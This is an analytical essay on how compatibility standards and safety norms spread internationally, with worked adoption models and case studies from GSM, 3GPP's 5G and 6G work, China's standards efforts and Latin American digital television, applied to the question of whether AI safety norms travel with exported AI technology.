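# How Competing Technical Standards Spread, and Whether AI Safety Norms Will Spread the Same Way

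## How technical standards spread, and how safety norms differ

A technical standard is a shared specification for how to build a product or how the product must behave. *China's standard power and its geopolitical implications for Europe* (Fägersten and Rühlig, 2019) gives the example of A4 paper. Paper mills and printer makers both follow the A4 format, so a sheet from one company fits a printer from another. A4 is a compatibility standard, which means its purpose is to let products work together. Standards for rail gauges, television signals and the radio link between a phone and a mast are also compatibility standards.

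A safety norm is a rule or settled practice meant to limit harm from a technology, whether or not products need it to work together. Limits on car exhaust and the practice of testing AI models for dangerous abilities before release are both safety norms. The second is an evaluation norm, which is a safety norm about what to test, who tests it, how they test it, and what follows from the result.

When rival powers sell incompatible technologies, a third country choosing among them adopts the compatibility standard of whichever seller it picks, but may or may not adopt that seller's safety norms. American and Chinese companies now compete to supply other countries with the AI stack, meaning the chips, data centres, cloud services, models and applications that AI needs. Whether rules about safety and testing will spread with those sales depends on how closely the spread of safety norms resembles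 the spread of technical standards.

### Standards from committees and standards from the market

*Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010) distinguishes four ways that technical standards become established. A single public agency with sole authority can write a specification and impose it. Several agencies can write competing specifications, and the agency that controls the most attractive market may win because producers prefer to build to one specification everywhere. Private companies can compete until one standard dominates, as happened with Microsoft Windows and the Blu-ray disc. Or companies or governments can agree on a specification together in a standards body. Two such bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), accounted for about 80 percent of international product standards when Büthe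 and Mattli wrote.

Standards from these bodies are formally voluntary. But World Trade Organization rules oblige member states to base regulations that affect market access on international standards whenever possible, and exporters often cannot enter a market without meeting those standards. A government that helps write a standard in Geneva can therefore shape what its companies may sell in places where it has no authority.

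### Why a government takes one standard and not another

The economic explanation starts with network effects, which means that each user of a standard gains when others use it too. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, traced that gain to several sources. A telephone is more useful when more people have one. A computer is more useful when many people own the same type, because programmers then write more software for it. A car is easier to maintain where enough people drive the same make to support good mechanics. Countries gain in similar ways. Neighbours that use the same rail gauge can run trains across their borders and share engineers and spare parts.

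In Katz and Shapiro's model, a buyer adds a basic valuation of the product to the value of the network, subtracts the price, and picks the brand with the highest total. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, assumed that a technology's payoff rises linearly with the number of earlier adopters, and showed that early chance events could then decide which technology took the whole market. In a numerical example from the economic historian Douglas Puffert's *Path Dependence*, two kinds of buyer each value their favourite technology 2 points above the other, and every ten adoptions add 1 point to a technology's payoff. Once one technology leads by more than twenty adoptions, every new buyer chooses it, including those who initially preferred its rival.

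Buyers are then held in place by switching costs, which are the costs of moving from one standard or supplier to another, including equipment, training and lost compatibility. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) used the typewriter keyboard to show how these costs build up. Typists' training had to match their typewriters, so each new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines more useful to employers. Retraining typists was expensive, but manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, so they adapted to the typists. The result was lock-in, where switching costs keep a buyer with a supplier or standard it would not choose if it were starting again.

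A simple adoption rule combines these ideas and adds a lender. A government picks the standard with the highest score *U*:

*U = q + b·n − p + f − c*

Here *q* is the quality of the technology, *n* the number of neighbours already using it, *b* the benefit from each of them, *p* the price, *f* the value of any financing that comes with the offer, and *c* the switching cost. Suppose standard A has a quality of 6 and standard B has a quality of 5, and each neighbour on the same standard adds a benefit of 1.5. Price and switching cost are the same for both, so they cancel out.

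| Situation | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First country, no loan | 6 | 5 | A |
| First country, B comes with a loan worth 2 | 6 | 7 | B |
| Its neighbour, no loan | 6 | 6.5 | B |
| Neighbour, after a new and incompatible generation arrives | 6 | 5 | A |

One loan has won two countries for B, the weaker technology, and made the next country more expensive for A's backers to win. A loan of just over 0.5 would have won the neighbour for A. But for a government that borders both B users, B scores 8 and A scores 6, so A's backers would have to lend more than 2.

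The two B users would now be better off if they both moved to A, where each would score 7.5 instead of 6.5. If only one moves, its score drops to 6, not counting the cost of new equipment. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, call the way early choices bind later ones "collective switching costs", though they add that lock-in is "seldom absolute".

A supplier can sometimes do without the loan. Buyers in Katz and Shapiro's model act on the network size they expect, so a product can dominate simply because everyone expects it to. If the first government believes that one neighbour is about to take B and that none will take A, B already scores 6.5 to A's 6, so a supplier state has good reason to publicise its agreements early.

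Companies that sell cheaply at first are doing something close to lending. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer 2005) describes firms that offer bargains to early adopters, whose choices influence later buyers, and then charge locked-in customers more. *Technology Adoption in the Presence of Network Externalities* (Katz and Shapiro 1986) models sponsors that accept losses in the hope of profiting once their standard has won. A state can also offer a tied loan, which the borrower must spend on goods or contractors from the lender's country. If the state wants exports or influence, it may be willing never to recover the money from the buyer.

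The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that buyers often get stuck with bad technology this way. In Puffert's account of the dispute, they argue that people who can foresee a better outcome have reason to coordinate on it, and that the owner of a superior product can subsidise early buyers until it catches on. They also attacked David's example, citing studies that put the advantage of the rival Dvorak keyboard at no more than 2 to 6 percent. Puffert answers that at the moment of choice nobody may know which technology will turn out better. For governments choosing among foreign suppliers, I would put the weight elsewhere than on foresight: 

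a subsidy can rescue the better technology, but it can just as well carry the worse one. In the example A's backers could have kept the first country with a loan of just over 1. The outcome turned on who was willing to lend.

Lock-in weakens when the technology itself changes. If a new generation does not work with the old one, the neighbour's installed equipment adds nothing, and the scores return to 6 and 5. To keep the country, B's seller then needs a new loan, unless existing sites, contracts and trained staff make switching to A cost more than 1. Lock-in persists when each generation has to fit the last, as with railways. Puffert traces the gauge now in use on more than half of the world's routes, 4 feet 8½ inches, to horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle. Engineers have mostly favoured a broader gauge, but new trains and track had to work with those already in use.

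### Politics inside standards bodies

Negotiation lets engineers in a committee look for the best design before anyone has bought anything, but the political scientist Stephen Krasner argued in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) that states mainly fight over who benefits. They usually agree that a common arrangement would be better than none, but disagree over which one to adopt because each option gives more to some of them than to others. In economic terms, they are already on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes from which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, and they disagree about which of those outcomes to choose.

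Krasner argues that relative power decides that fight. States made no common rules for radio broadcasting or satellite remote sensing, where power was very unequal and they disagreed on basic principles, and the stronger states did as they pleased. They did make rules for allocating radio frequencies, where power was more even and they needed one another's cooperation, and they changed those rules when new technologies shifted the balance of power.

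Büthe and Mattli accept that standards create winners and losers but doubt that national power predicts who they are. If it did, American and European companies should have felt much the same about the move to international standard-setting, because the United States and Europe are closely matched in power. But in a 2001–02 survey, 93 percent of European respondents agreed that standards should come first and foremost from the international level, compared with 52 percent of American respondents.

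Büthe and Mattli attribute this to procedure. ISO and IEC give each country one vote at the end, but participants fix the scope of a standard in the early drafts and normally cannot reopen it later. Committees can overrule an objection that lacks a technical reason. These rules favour people who hear of a proposal early and arrive with one national position. A European country usually has a single standards body that can provide early notice and a single position. American companies deal with hundreds of competing bodies, which treat news of international work as something to sell to their own members. Poorer countries have difficulty taking part because it requires travel money and experts' time.

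China has tried to spread its standards through both international committees and construction abroad. Fägersten and Rühlig found that its share of ISO secretariat posts grew between 2011 and 2018, although committees rejected most Chinese proposals for new work at an early stage, many of them for poor quality. When a Chinese company builds a railway or a power grid abroad to Chinese specifications, it sets a standard there without a committee vote.

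### Why a safety norm is different

Büthe and Mattli recount that when fire destroyed much of central Baltimore in 1904, crews came from as far away as New York, but most of them had to stand by because their hoses did not fit the city's hydrants. A common coupling would have made Baltimore safer simply by making the equipment fit. Büthe and Mattli also mention gas stoves, for which a standard can specify a design that keeps the oven's heat from opening a leak. A stove that fails to meet this standard still connects to the pipe and cooks. Most AI safety norms are like the stove standard, because an untested model answers questions as readily as one that has passed every test.

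Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *International "Standards" and International Governance*, argue that network effects produce a coordination problem, in which each party gains by doing what the others do. In their theory, standards that limit harm to others instead face a Prisoners' Dilemma, in which each party does better by breaking the rule whatever the others do, though all would be better off if everyone kept it.

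Suppose a safety test costs a country 3, saves it 1 in accidents at home and spares its neighbour harm worth 4. If both countries test, each gains 2. If only one tests, it loses 2 and the other gains 4. Each country does better by skipping the test whatever the other does, so both skip it and gain nothing.

An outside check can change the answer. An adopter follows a safety norm only if

*d + π·m > k*

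where *d* is the adopter's own benefit, *π* the chance that a check catches a breach, *m* the penalty and *k* the cost of complying. With *d* = 1, *m* = 10 and *k* = 3, checks must succeed more than one time in five. If inspectors cannot get in, or cannot recognise a breach when they see one, a heavy penalty on paper achieves little. If the penalty is the loss of a large export market, worth 40, a success rate just above one in twenty is enough.

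This rule does not include the number of neighbours, so a hundred compliant countries do not by themselves give the next one a reason to comply. They may give it a reason not to, since it benefits from their caution even if it does not comply. A norm can still spread in two ways. First, some norms are worth following whatever others do, because *d* is larger than *k*. For example, a company that would lose its customers over a leak of private data has its own reasons to test for leaks. Second, a network operator can refuse to connect equipment that has not passed a conformity assessment, a check by testing, inspection or audit that a product or organisation meets a standard. Breaking the norm then disconnects the user, so the norm spreads much as a compatibility standard would.

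Competition between governments can loosen safety rules or tighten them. *International policy preferences, technological standard-setting and digital television* (García Leiva, 2011) traces the terms for both effects. The American judge Louis Brandeis introduced the phrase "race to the bottom" in 1933. William Cary revived the idea in 1974, observing that Delaware attracted corporations with lenient company law and so put pressure on other states to relax theirs. In 1995, David Vogel described the opposite, a race to the top, and named it the California effect because others followed that state's strict car-emission standards. The European Union's influence on companies that want to sell there is called the Brussels effect.

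García Leiva uses "race to the top" to describe digital television, where the United States, Europe and Japan each developed an advanced system and then pushed other countries to adopt it (Brazil chose a modified version of Japan's). The three were competing for industrial advantage, and better picture quality doesn't make anyone safer. But safety claims can also be used to gain industrial advantage. In 1986 a Japanese consumer-safety association adopted a ski standard that no foreign manufacturer met, arguing that Japanese snow was different.

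### Four carriers

A safety norm needs a carrier to bring it into a country, because network effects do not bring it in. The carrier can be the product itself, a contract or loan, a law governing market access, or a shared institution.

When a developer trains a chatbot to refuse requests for help with building a bomb, every customer abroad gets the refusals along with the chatbot, with almost no effort or expense, because the developer has already done the work. The norm spreads with the product for as long as customers cannot change the product. But anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so a user who dislikes the refusals can train them away.

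A contract can govern more of the buyer's conduct. A company that sells AI chips to a foreign data centre might require the owner to let auditors see who rents the machines, which raises the chance of catching a breach. But to the buyer, such a condition works like a higher price. In the example above, if B comes without a loan, A's seller can attach conditions that make its offer up to 1 worse for the first country before B becomes the better offer. If B comes with its loan, A's seller has no room for conditions unless A's own backers lend too. Sellers therefore have the least room to insist on conditions in the early sales that matter most for winning the market.

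A law governing market access makes the developer responsible for meeting its requirements. For example, a government might bar AI systems that screen job applicants until the developer has documented tests for bias. A foreign developer then has to run the tests or give up that market. Whether people in other countries benefit depends on whether the developer sells them the same version.

Shared institutions mostly affect how much work checking takes and how well it is done. Testing institutes from several governments can examine one AI model by an agreed method and compare results, which saves each of them some work and makes it more likely that someone notices a fault. Such a group usually cannot impose a penalty, which leaves *m* at zero, so its method spreads only to those who gain more from testing than they spend on it.

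## Telecom standards from GSM to 5G: rivalry in markets and standards bodies

A phone can connect only to a mast that uses the same radio interface, so a country that wants mobile telephony has to choose a compatibility standard. In the 1990s most countries chose between two incompatible digital systems: GSM, which European telephone operators had designed together, and CDMA (code-division multiple access), which the American company Qualcomm had developed. GSM divides a radio channel into time slots and gives each call its own slot. CDMA lets many phones transmit on one channel at once, and the mast separates their signals using a code that each phone mixes into its own.

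### How GSM beat CDMA

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI, 2013) traces GSM's success to a 1982 agreement among European countries to reserve the same band of radio frequencies and write one standard for it. Operators from 13 countries then spent five years on the design. According to Dupuis (2007), *From Concept To Reality*, they expected the standard to make equipment cheaper through large-scale production and to allow roaming, which lets subscribers use their phones on foreign networks.

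By February 1987 they had agreed on the basic design, but manufacturers had little reason to invest in chips and base stations until someone promised to buy them. An operator that bought alone would have had no other networks for its customers to roam on. That year, ministers from France, Germany, Italy and Britain signed a declaration in Bonn calling for an agreement among operators. The Science Museum holds the British copy (*Official UK copy of the Bonn GSM mobile phone agreement, 1987*). On 7 September 1987, 15 operators from 13 countries signed the agreement in Copenhagen, according to GSMA's *Global Mobile Communication is 20 years old* (2007).

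Ericsson's *All agreed* describes how network operators in 13 countries promised that their next networks would follow the common GSM standard and open in 1991. Before GSM had any users, the agreement gave every buyer and supplier the same expectation of how large the network would be.

Stephen Temple, a British official who helped draft the agreement, credited it twenty years later with three effects on the market (Temple, 2007, *GSM MOU*). Coordinated purchasing persuaded suppliers to industrialise the technology. Roaming made GSM a "must have" for business customers. And the agreement left room for competition at every level, from chips to networks, so an operator unhappy with one supplier could switch to another without changing standards.

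Patents put newcomers to GSM at a disadvantage. A Franco-German research programme had planned to share its inventions without royalties, and the operators tried to extend similar terms to other companies, but Temple concedes that they did not entirely succeed. Bekkers, Duysters and Verspagen (2000), in *Intellectual property rights, strategic technology agreements and market structure*, point out that the designers had tried hard to stop any single patent holder from blocking the standard. The finished standard still contained many essential patents, which any company making a GSM product would infringe without a licence. The large European suppliers shared the technology through cross-licences, which let them use each other's patents, while newcomers with no patents to trade had to pay.

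That did not slow GSM much. The GSMA, the operators' trade association that grew out of the Copenhagen agreement, gives a timeline of GSM's spread in *Our history*. Telecom Finland and Vodafone made the first roaming deal in 1992. In 1993, Telstra of Australia became the first operator from outside Europe to join, and 32 networks were on air in 18 countries or territories. By the end of 1996, there were 167 networks in 94 countries.

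CDMA's first large national deployment, in South Korea, opened only that year. CDMA was arguably the better radio technology, and European and Japanese companies adopted code division when they designed GSM's successor, W-CDMA. In terms of the adoption rule, CDMA had the higher *q*, but so many neighbours and visitors already used GSM that *b·n* outweighed the difference. American operators were free to pick either system, and 15 GSM networks were on air in the United States by 1997.

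In 2005 GSM held three-quarters of the world market, with more than 1.5 billion of 2.2 billion mobile connections. CDMA had most of the rest, mainly in the Americas and parts of Asia.

The American government tried to raise CDMA's share through trade diplomacy. American officials pressed China to admit CDMA during the talks over its entry to the World Trade Organization. In 2002 China Unicom, the smaller of the country's two mobile operators, opened a CDMA network beside its existing GSM one. By the end of 2007 the CDMA network had roughly 42 million subscribers, while the two operators' GSM networks had nearly 500 million. Pressure on a government could get a CDMA network built, and one that size was worth a good deal to Qualcomm, but it could not make subscribers give up GSM phones that already worked almost everywhere.

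GSM spread a safety norm as part of the product. The specification included encryption of the radio link, so foreign buyers got protection against eavesdropping without passing a law or asking for it. They did not all get the same protection, because European governments restricted exports of the stronger cipher, A5/1. The designers wrote a weaker one, A5/2, for other markets, and researchers broke it in 1999. An operator could also switch encryption off, and calls still went through. The strength of the norm therefore depended on which version the seller was willing to ship and the operator was willing to run.

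### China's national standards

China bought GSM and CDMA from foreign companies and paid royalties on both. For third-generation (3G) mobile networks, it backed its own standard, TD-SCDMA. W-CDMA networks usually send and receive on two separate frequencies, while TD-SCDMA used one frequency and alternated rapidly between sending and receiving (time division duplex). Morris (2019), in *Huawei Has Billions Riding on Claim to Be 5G Patents Powerhouse*, describes the plan as an attempt to make TD-SCDMA a major global standard by introducing it quickly in markets where China had influence.

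TD-SCDMA came too late to spread abroad. The first W-CDMA network opened in 2001, and by 2006 about 120 were running in more than 50 countries. China did not license a TD-SCDMA network until January 2009. China Mobile then signed up close to 200 million users within five years, but a foreign government comparing the two standards would still have found dozens of countries using W-CDMA, only China using TD-SCDMA, and far more phones available for W-CDMA. Huawei and ZTE, China's two large equipment makers, were the obvious companies to promote TD-SCDMA abroad, but they were already selling GSM and W-CDMA networks there and had no need to persuade customers to take a less popular system.

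The second attempt concerned Wi-Fi security. By 2001, researchers had broken the encryption used in early Wi-Fi networks, and it urgently needed replacing. China wrote a replacement called WAPI and announced in 2003 that wireless equipment sold in the country would have to use it. The government kept the cipher secret and shared it only with a small group of Chinese companies, so a foreign manufacturer would have had to work with one of them, often a competitor, to sell a laptop in China. The American government objected that this was a trade barrier, and China suspended the requirement in 2004.

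China then took WAPI to the international committees, which in 2006 chose a rival design from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the American-based engineers' association that writes the Wi-Fi standards. Laptops and routers around the world already followed the IEEE's specifications, and its new design fixed the same security problem as WAPI. China later used a market-access law to make phone makers include WAPI, alongside ordinary Wi-Fi security, in phones sold there. Manufacturers had nothing to gain from adding WAPI to products sold elsewhere, and it was hard to recommend on its merits because nobody abroad could examine its cipher.

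### Rivals in one organisation

The competing systems merged through the 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), founded in 1998. It began with W-CDMA, while Qualcomm and its customers developed their own successor to CDMA in a separate body. For the fourth generation (4G), Verizon, the largest American CDMA operator, chose 3GPP's design, LTE, and Qualcomm gave up its alternative in 2008. LTE also accommodated China's expertise in time division, because it has one version for paired frequencies and another for a single frequency. 3GPP's design was the only serious candidate for 5G.

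3GPP is a partnership of seven regional standards organisations: two from Japan and one each from Europe, North America, China, South Korea and India. A company becomes a member of 3GPP by joining one of the seven, which need not be the one in its home region. Huawei, for example, has taken part through both the Chinese organisation and ETSI, the European one, according to *Mapping the International 5G Standards Landscape* (2021), a report by the American think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation.

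Work on a feature usually starts when several companies propose a study of it. At least four members have to support the proposal before a group takes it up. Members then send written contributions to a working group, argue over them in meetings, and settle hundreds or thousands of small questions. The chair decides when the group has reached consensus. An editor collects the agreements into a draft, and a quarterly plenary meeting approves the specifications. Specifications have no legal force until the regional organisations publish them as standards.

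If a working group cannot reach consensus, the chair can call a vote, and a proposal needs 71 percent to pass. Members lose their voting rights if they miss too many meetings in a row. That favours companies that can afford to send people. ITIF cites an estimate of about $300,000 a year for one engineer. But votes on technical questions are rare. ITIF found five in two years, one of which 3GPP cancelled.

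Chairs therefore matter more than formal votes. *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* (2023) describes the rules meant to limit what a company can gain from holding a chair. Working groups elect their officers every two years by secret ballot, with the same 71 percent threshold. A chair and vice-chair may not come from the same region or company group unless nobody else is available. Chairs must act impartially on behalf of 3GPP, not their employers. Members who doubt a chair's impartiality can have an objection recorded and take it to the project's coordinating group.

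### LDPC, polar codes and Lenovo's votes

The best-known dispute in 5G was about error-correcting codes. Radio noise corrupts some of the bits in every transmission, so the sender adds extra bits that let the receiver work out the original message. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that every noisy channel has a maximum rate of reliable communication. Engineers want a code that comes close to that rate and that a cheap chip can decode quickly.

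Qualcomm and other companies favoured low-density parity-check codes (LDPC). The sender adds extra bits, chosen so that small groups of bits each contain an even number of ones. If a group arrives with an odd number, it contains an error. Each bit belongs to several groups, so the receiver can look for bits shared by the failed checks, correct its guesses and check again. A chip can run many of these checks at once, which makes LDPC well suited to large blocks of data at high speed.

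Huawei favoured polar codes, which the Turkish professor Erdal Arıkan invented. To see how they work, suppose a channel loses half the bits sent over it. The sender takes two bits and transmits their sum (counting 1 + 1 as 0), then the second bit by itself. The receiver needs both transmissions to recover the first bit, so it fails 75 percent of the time. Once it has the first bit, it can recover the second from either transmission, so it fails only 25 percent of the time. Repeating the step on pairs of pairs gives four bit positions with failure rates of about 94, 56, 44 and 6 percent. The average stays at 50 percent, but after many rounds nearly all the positions are either almost perfect or almost useless. The sender puts the message in the good positions and fills the bad ones with values set in advance.

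3GPP had to choose codes for user data, which often comes in large blocks, and for the short control signals that tell a phone when and how to transmit. It decided at three meetings in 2016. *global 5G standards*, a summary of reporting by the Chinese magazine Caixin, gives the account of Huang Ying, a vice-president of the Chinese computer maker Lenovo. At Gothenburg and Lisbon, Lenovo supported LDPC, as did many other Chinese and foreign companies. Delegates accepted LDPC for larger blocks but left the smaller ones open. Huawei and Lenovo then discussed their differences, and at the next meeting, in Nevada, Lenovo supported polar codes. The final compromise used LDPC for the data channel and polar codes for the control channel.

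Morris calls this a massive win for Huawei, which had built a strong patent position in polar codes. Every 5G phone has to read control signals, so every phone maker needs the patents. But Huawei's side had lost the larger channel, and holding essential patents did not let Huawei charge the most. According to ITIF, Huawei planned in 2021 to charge $2.50 a handset, while Ericsson could collect up to $5 and Qualcomm up to $16.25 at rates reported in 2017. The gap is wide, though these are published maximums from different years and companies negotiate discounts.

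American critics say that Chinese companies vote as a bloc for whatever their government prefers. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, listed coordinated voting among its concerns in 2020. The usual example is Lenovo's switch. ITIF quotes Lenovo's founder, Liu Chuanzhi, who wrote that Chinese companies "should be united", and infers that Liu put China's interests above Lenovo's.

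Chinese companies did not vote as a disciplined bloc in 2016. Lenovo voted against Huawei at two consecutive meetings, as did many other Chinese firms, and Liu was answering Chinese critics who had attacked Lenovo online for not backing Huawei. Huawei lobbied Lenovo between meetings, as companies from every country do, and Lenovo changed sides. Huang had an obvious interest in calling the dispute commercial, but Caixin found that 3GPP's public documents and another person at the meetings supported the account. None of this rules out pressure from Beijing, and Chinese companies may well have learned from the public anger that followed to vote together next time.

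The voting rule limits what Chinese members could achieve by voting together. In October 2021, 185 of 3GPP's 764 members came from China, according to SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standardisation. If everybody voted, a united Chinese bloc would have 24 percent of the vote, too little to block a proposal. If only 70 percent of the other members voted, the bloc would have 31 percent and could block one. To pass a proposal that all other voters opposed, it would need at least 504 of the other 579 members not to vote. ITIF's count for the same year was lower, about 138 Chinese members out of 710. So coordination could delay a decision or force a bargain, and may have contributed to the compromise on codes, but it could not impose a standard.

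### Measuring China's influence

Figures on Chinese participation in standards bodies support different conclusions, partly because researchers count different things. SESEC counted chairs and vice-chairs across 3GPP's technical groups and found that the Chinese share rose from 17 percent in 2012 to 19 percent in 2017 and 36 percent in 2021. *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* compares chairs with attendance at three bodies: 3GPP, the IEEE group responsible for Wi-Fi, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's main protocols. It found that Westerners were still a large majority of attendees, and that Chinese participants made up a smaller share of chairs than of attendees.

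Huawei stands out more than China as a whole. In the most recent years covered, it sent more people to each of the three bodies than any other organisation did, the first time one company had led in all of them. It also held more chairs than its attendance would predict, as did other large companies, including Ericsson, Nokia and Qualcomm at 3GPP. Huawei has hired far more people with prior standards experience than any competitor has. Since that experience is the best predictor of who becomes a chair, Huawei will probably hold more chairs in future.

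Regional rankings of leadership in 3GPP can depend on which posts are counted. ITIF's figures for 2011 to 2021 cover one of its three main branches, which handles services and system design. Members affiliated with China held 11 chairs there, and members affiliated with North America held 5. Including vice-chairs puts North America ahead by 55 posts to 37. These totals assign each company to its parent's home region. Counting by the organisation a company formally joined gives different totals, because Apple has taken part through a British subsidiary registered in Europe, and Huawei's American subsidiary Futurewei through the North American partner.

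The count of chairs also doesn't show whether any of them used the position to help their employer, for example by delaying a discussion or declaring consensus early. A chair who applies the rules fairly may do nothing for their employer, and may even be less free to argue for its proposals.

Counts of contributions to 3GPP are a poor measure of a company's influence on 5G. In 2019 the patent-data company IPlytics credited Huawei with 19,473 contributions to 5G, of which 3GPP had approved 30 percent, and Ericsson with 15,072, of which it had approved 34 percent. But Qualcomm's *Counting 3GPP contributions* explains that companies used to inflate their totals by splitting one idea across several documents, until 2017, when the working group on the radio's physical layer limited each company to one contribution per agenda item. Counting only approved documents does not solve the problem. At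 that group's meeting in May 2022, members submitted 2,586 documents and the group approved 21: an agenda, a report and 19 letters to other groups. None contained a company's technical idea. The ideas that the group accepted went into an editor's summary, and the documents that proposed them stayed marked as "noted" or "not treated". At a meeting in March 2019, 96 of the 103 approved documents were corrections to existing text, including spelling corrections.

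Qualcomm stands to benefit from this argument, because it earns more from patents than its rivals and submits fewer documents than Huawei, but the meeting records support it. Instead of counting documents, Qualcomm proposes following each feature from the first proposal to the final specification to see whose ideas survived. This takes expert labour and doesn't produce a ranking of companies, but it makes the dispute over codes understandable. Huawei won a valuable part of the standard in that dispute and lost a larger one, and a count of documents would not have shown either result.

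Patent totals have a similar flaw. Morris cites figures from the consultant John Strand showing that Chinese companies accounted for 116 of 2,693 European filings in telecom and connectivity in 2008, and 1,478 of 3,717 in 2017. This rise from 4 to 40 percent shows that Chinese companies became serious participants, but not how many of the patents anyone needs. One of Morris's sources described an unwritten understanding in 3GPP that no company may dominate a standard, which would leave Huawei with 8 to 10 percent of 5G, about the same as any other large contributor.

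### New IP at the ITU

Unlike 3GPP, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, has governments as its members, and companies take part beside them. Western companies prefer industry-run bodies. Chinese companies, which arrived later, found more opportunity at the ITU, where they have also brought proposals on facial recognition. ITU decisions can matter a great deal to third countries, because some governments in Africa and Asia adopt its standards as regulation. Few of these countries have companies at 3GPP, where ITIF counted 710 members, two of them from Africa.

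In September 2019 Huawei, China Mobile, China Unicom and China's industry ministry proposed that the ITU begin work on a new design for the internet, called New IP. The existing Internet Protocol puts the sender's and receiver's addresses on each packet, and the networks in between forward it as best they can, without guaranteeing when it will arrive. New IP would have allowed addresses of different lengths, so that a tiny sensor and a satellite network could each use a suitable format. Packets would have carried instructions about acceptable delay, for uses such as remote surgery. The design would also have built identity checks into the network, along with a way to cut off traffic from a particular source.

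Critics focused on that last part. A network that can identify and cut off the source of traffic would help to stop attacks that flood websites, but it would also help governments silence people. There was also a dispute over who should have authority over internet protocols. The IETF lets any engineer take part and has no government members, so moving the design work to the ITU would have given states a say they did not have before.

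New IP never became a standard. The United States and European governments opposed it, and the ITU normally needs broad agreement among its members before it starts work of this size. The IETF replied that engineers could extend the existing protocols to meet the needs New IP's backers described, and that some of this work was already under way. Even if the ITU had approved New IP, it would have faced the same problem as TD-SCDMA. Billions of devices use the Internet Protocol, and the companies that would have had to build the replacement mostly do their standards work at the IETF. Some countries could have written an ITU standard into their regulations, perhaps those buying new networks from Huawei, but other countries would have had no reason to follow.

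Of the Chinese proposals described here, only this one included rules about conduct in its design. The protocol would have determined who may be identified and who may be disconnected, and a country that imported the routers would have adopted those rules too.

### 6G and the chance of a split

American and Chinese companies are working on 6G in the same 3GPP meetings. Three 3GPP groups met in Dalian, China, in May 2026, according to the research company Ofinno. More than 590 delegates attended the June plenary in Singapore, which set the timetable for Release 21, the first set of 6G specifications. IEEE ComSoc's *3GPP approves timelines for Release 21* (2026) reports that members should finish the detailed protocols by December 2028 and the final code by March 2029.

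Much of the 6G radio design is already agreed. 6G will use the same family of signals as 5G and largely reuse its channel codes, so the bargain of 2016 will probably last into the 2030s. *Building the 6G standard* (Montojo, 2026), written for Qualcomm, describes 5G technology as the foundation of the 6G radio interface. The unsettled questions are mostly about money and existing equipment. Operators want to know how they will move from 5G to 6G, and the June meeting did not resolve this. According to IEEE ComSoc's *NGMN Addresses Multi-RAT Spectrum Sharing Ahead of 3GPP RAN#114 Meeting*, operators were still weighing in early December whether the core network should evolve from 5G's or start afresh. The next plenary opens in Boston on 7 December 2026.

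Governments have been forming groups around this process. In February 2024 ten of them, including the United States, Japan and Britain, endorsed principles for a secure, open and global 6G in NTIA's *Joint Statement Endorsing Principles for 6G* (2024). On 27 July 2026 the NTIA, the American agency for telecommunications policy, launched a larger effort with 25 governments. NTIA's *Call to Action for 6G Leadership and Security* (2026) commits them to exchange contacts within a month, share findings within three, and meet in person in 2027. They may also coordinate on security standards in the existing bodies and help pay for trusted networks abroad through their trade and development finance agencies. This funding is the *f* in the adoption rule, and it could affect third countries more than the governments' statements about standards.

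The text asks governments to avoid duplicating the work of industry bodies and leaves each free to take its own position in them. It does not set up a rival to 3GPP. IEEE ComSoc's *How NTIA “Call to Action for 6G Leadership and Security” might influence* lists India, Vietnam, Malaysia and Mexico among the countries that have not signed. In *Competition in the age of 6G*, published in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, Lan Xinzhen (2026) called the initiative an attempt to reduce China's influence. Lan argued that no small coalition can dictate 6G standards and that a divided system would raise costs for developing countries. Equipment makers also worry about a split. In 2021 Ericsson's chief executive, Börje Ekholm, warned that a separate Chinese ecosystem would be "formidable competition", as Bicheno (2021) reported in *Ericsson CEO warns of Chinese advantage if 6G standard splits*.

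Tomás (2026), in *6G standards face fragmentation risk amid spectrum and AI disputes, Téral says*, reports one research firm's view that disputes over radio frequencies and network architecture could fragment 6G, even though the technology will change only gradually. A split over frequencies is more likely, because a country can reserve different bands without leaving the common standard. Phones then need more radio parts and cost more, but they still work. Governments will negotiate over frequencies at an ITU conference in Shanghai in October and November 2027.

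A split into two incompatible radio systems currently looks unlikely. Companies on both sides hold patents in the shared design and would lose foreign customers by leaving it, and neither side has offered other countries a replacement. Countries may well divide over suppliers instead, since a country can exclude Huawei's equipment and still use a standard that Huawei helped to write. A split into separate systems would be visible early, because a country that wanted international recognition for its own 6G radio system would have to submit it to the ITU between February 2027 and February 2029.

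## Digital television in Latin America

Between 2004 and 2011, most Latin American governments chose a system for digital television. The United States promoted ATSC, Europe DVB-T, and Japan ISDB-T. China introduced a fourth system, DTMB, in 2006, too late to compete for the region's two largest markets, Mexico and Brazil. A receiver built for one system could not show broadcasts made in another, so each government had to choose one for the whole country.

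### What the systems could do

All four systems compress pictures and sound so that several programmes fit into the radio channel that one analogue programme used to fill. ATSC sends the data on a single carrier wave, which covers large areas with little power but works poorly when the signal echoes off hills and buildings. DVB-T and ISDB-T spread the data over thousands of narrow carriers. Each carrier sends data slowly enough for an echo to die away before the receiver reads the next piece.

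ISDB-T also divides the channel into 13 segments, and a broadcaster can use one of them for a sturdier, low-resolution picture that a phone can receive. According to Badillo Matos's *Economía política de los estándares de televisión digital* (2012), no other system could serve both television sets and phones on the same channel when Latin American governments ran their studies. The American system had no mobile version until 2009. Europe had developed a separate system for phones, DVB-H, but it needed its own frequencies and therefore its own licences. Those licences might go to telephone companies, so the choice of system affected who would control mobile television.

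The systems were otherwise about equally good. In a 2006 resolution, which Badillo Matos quotes, the Argentine government concluded that no system had a large enough technical lead to decide the choice.

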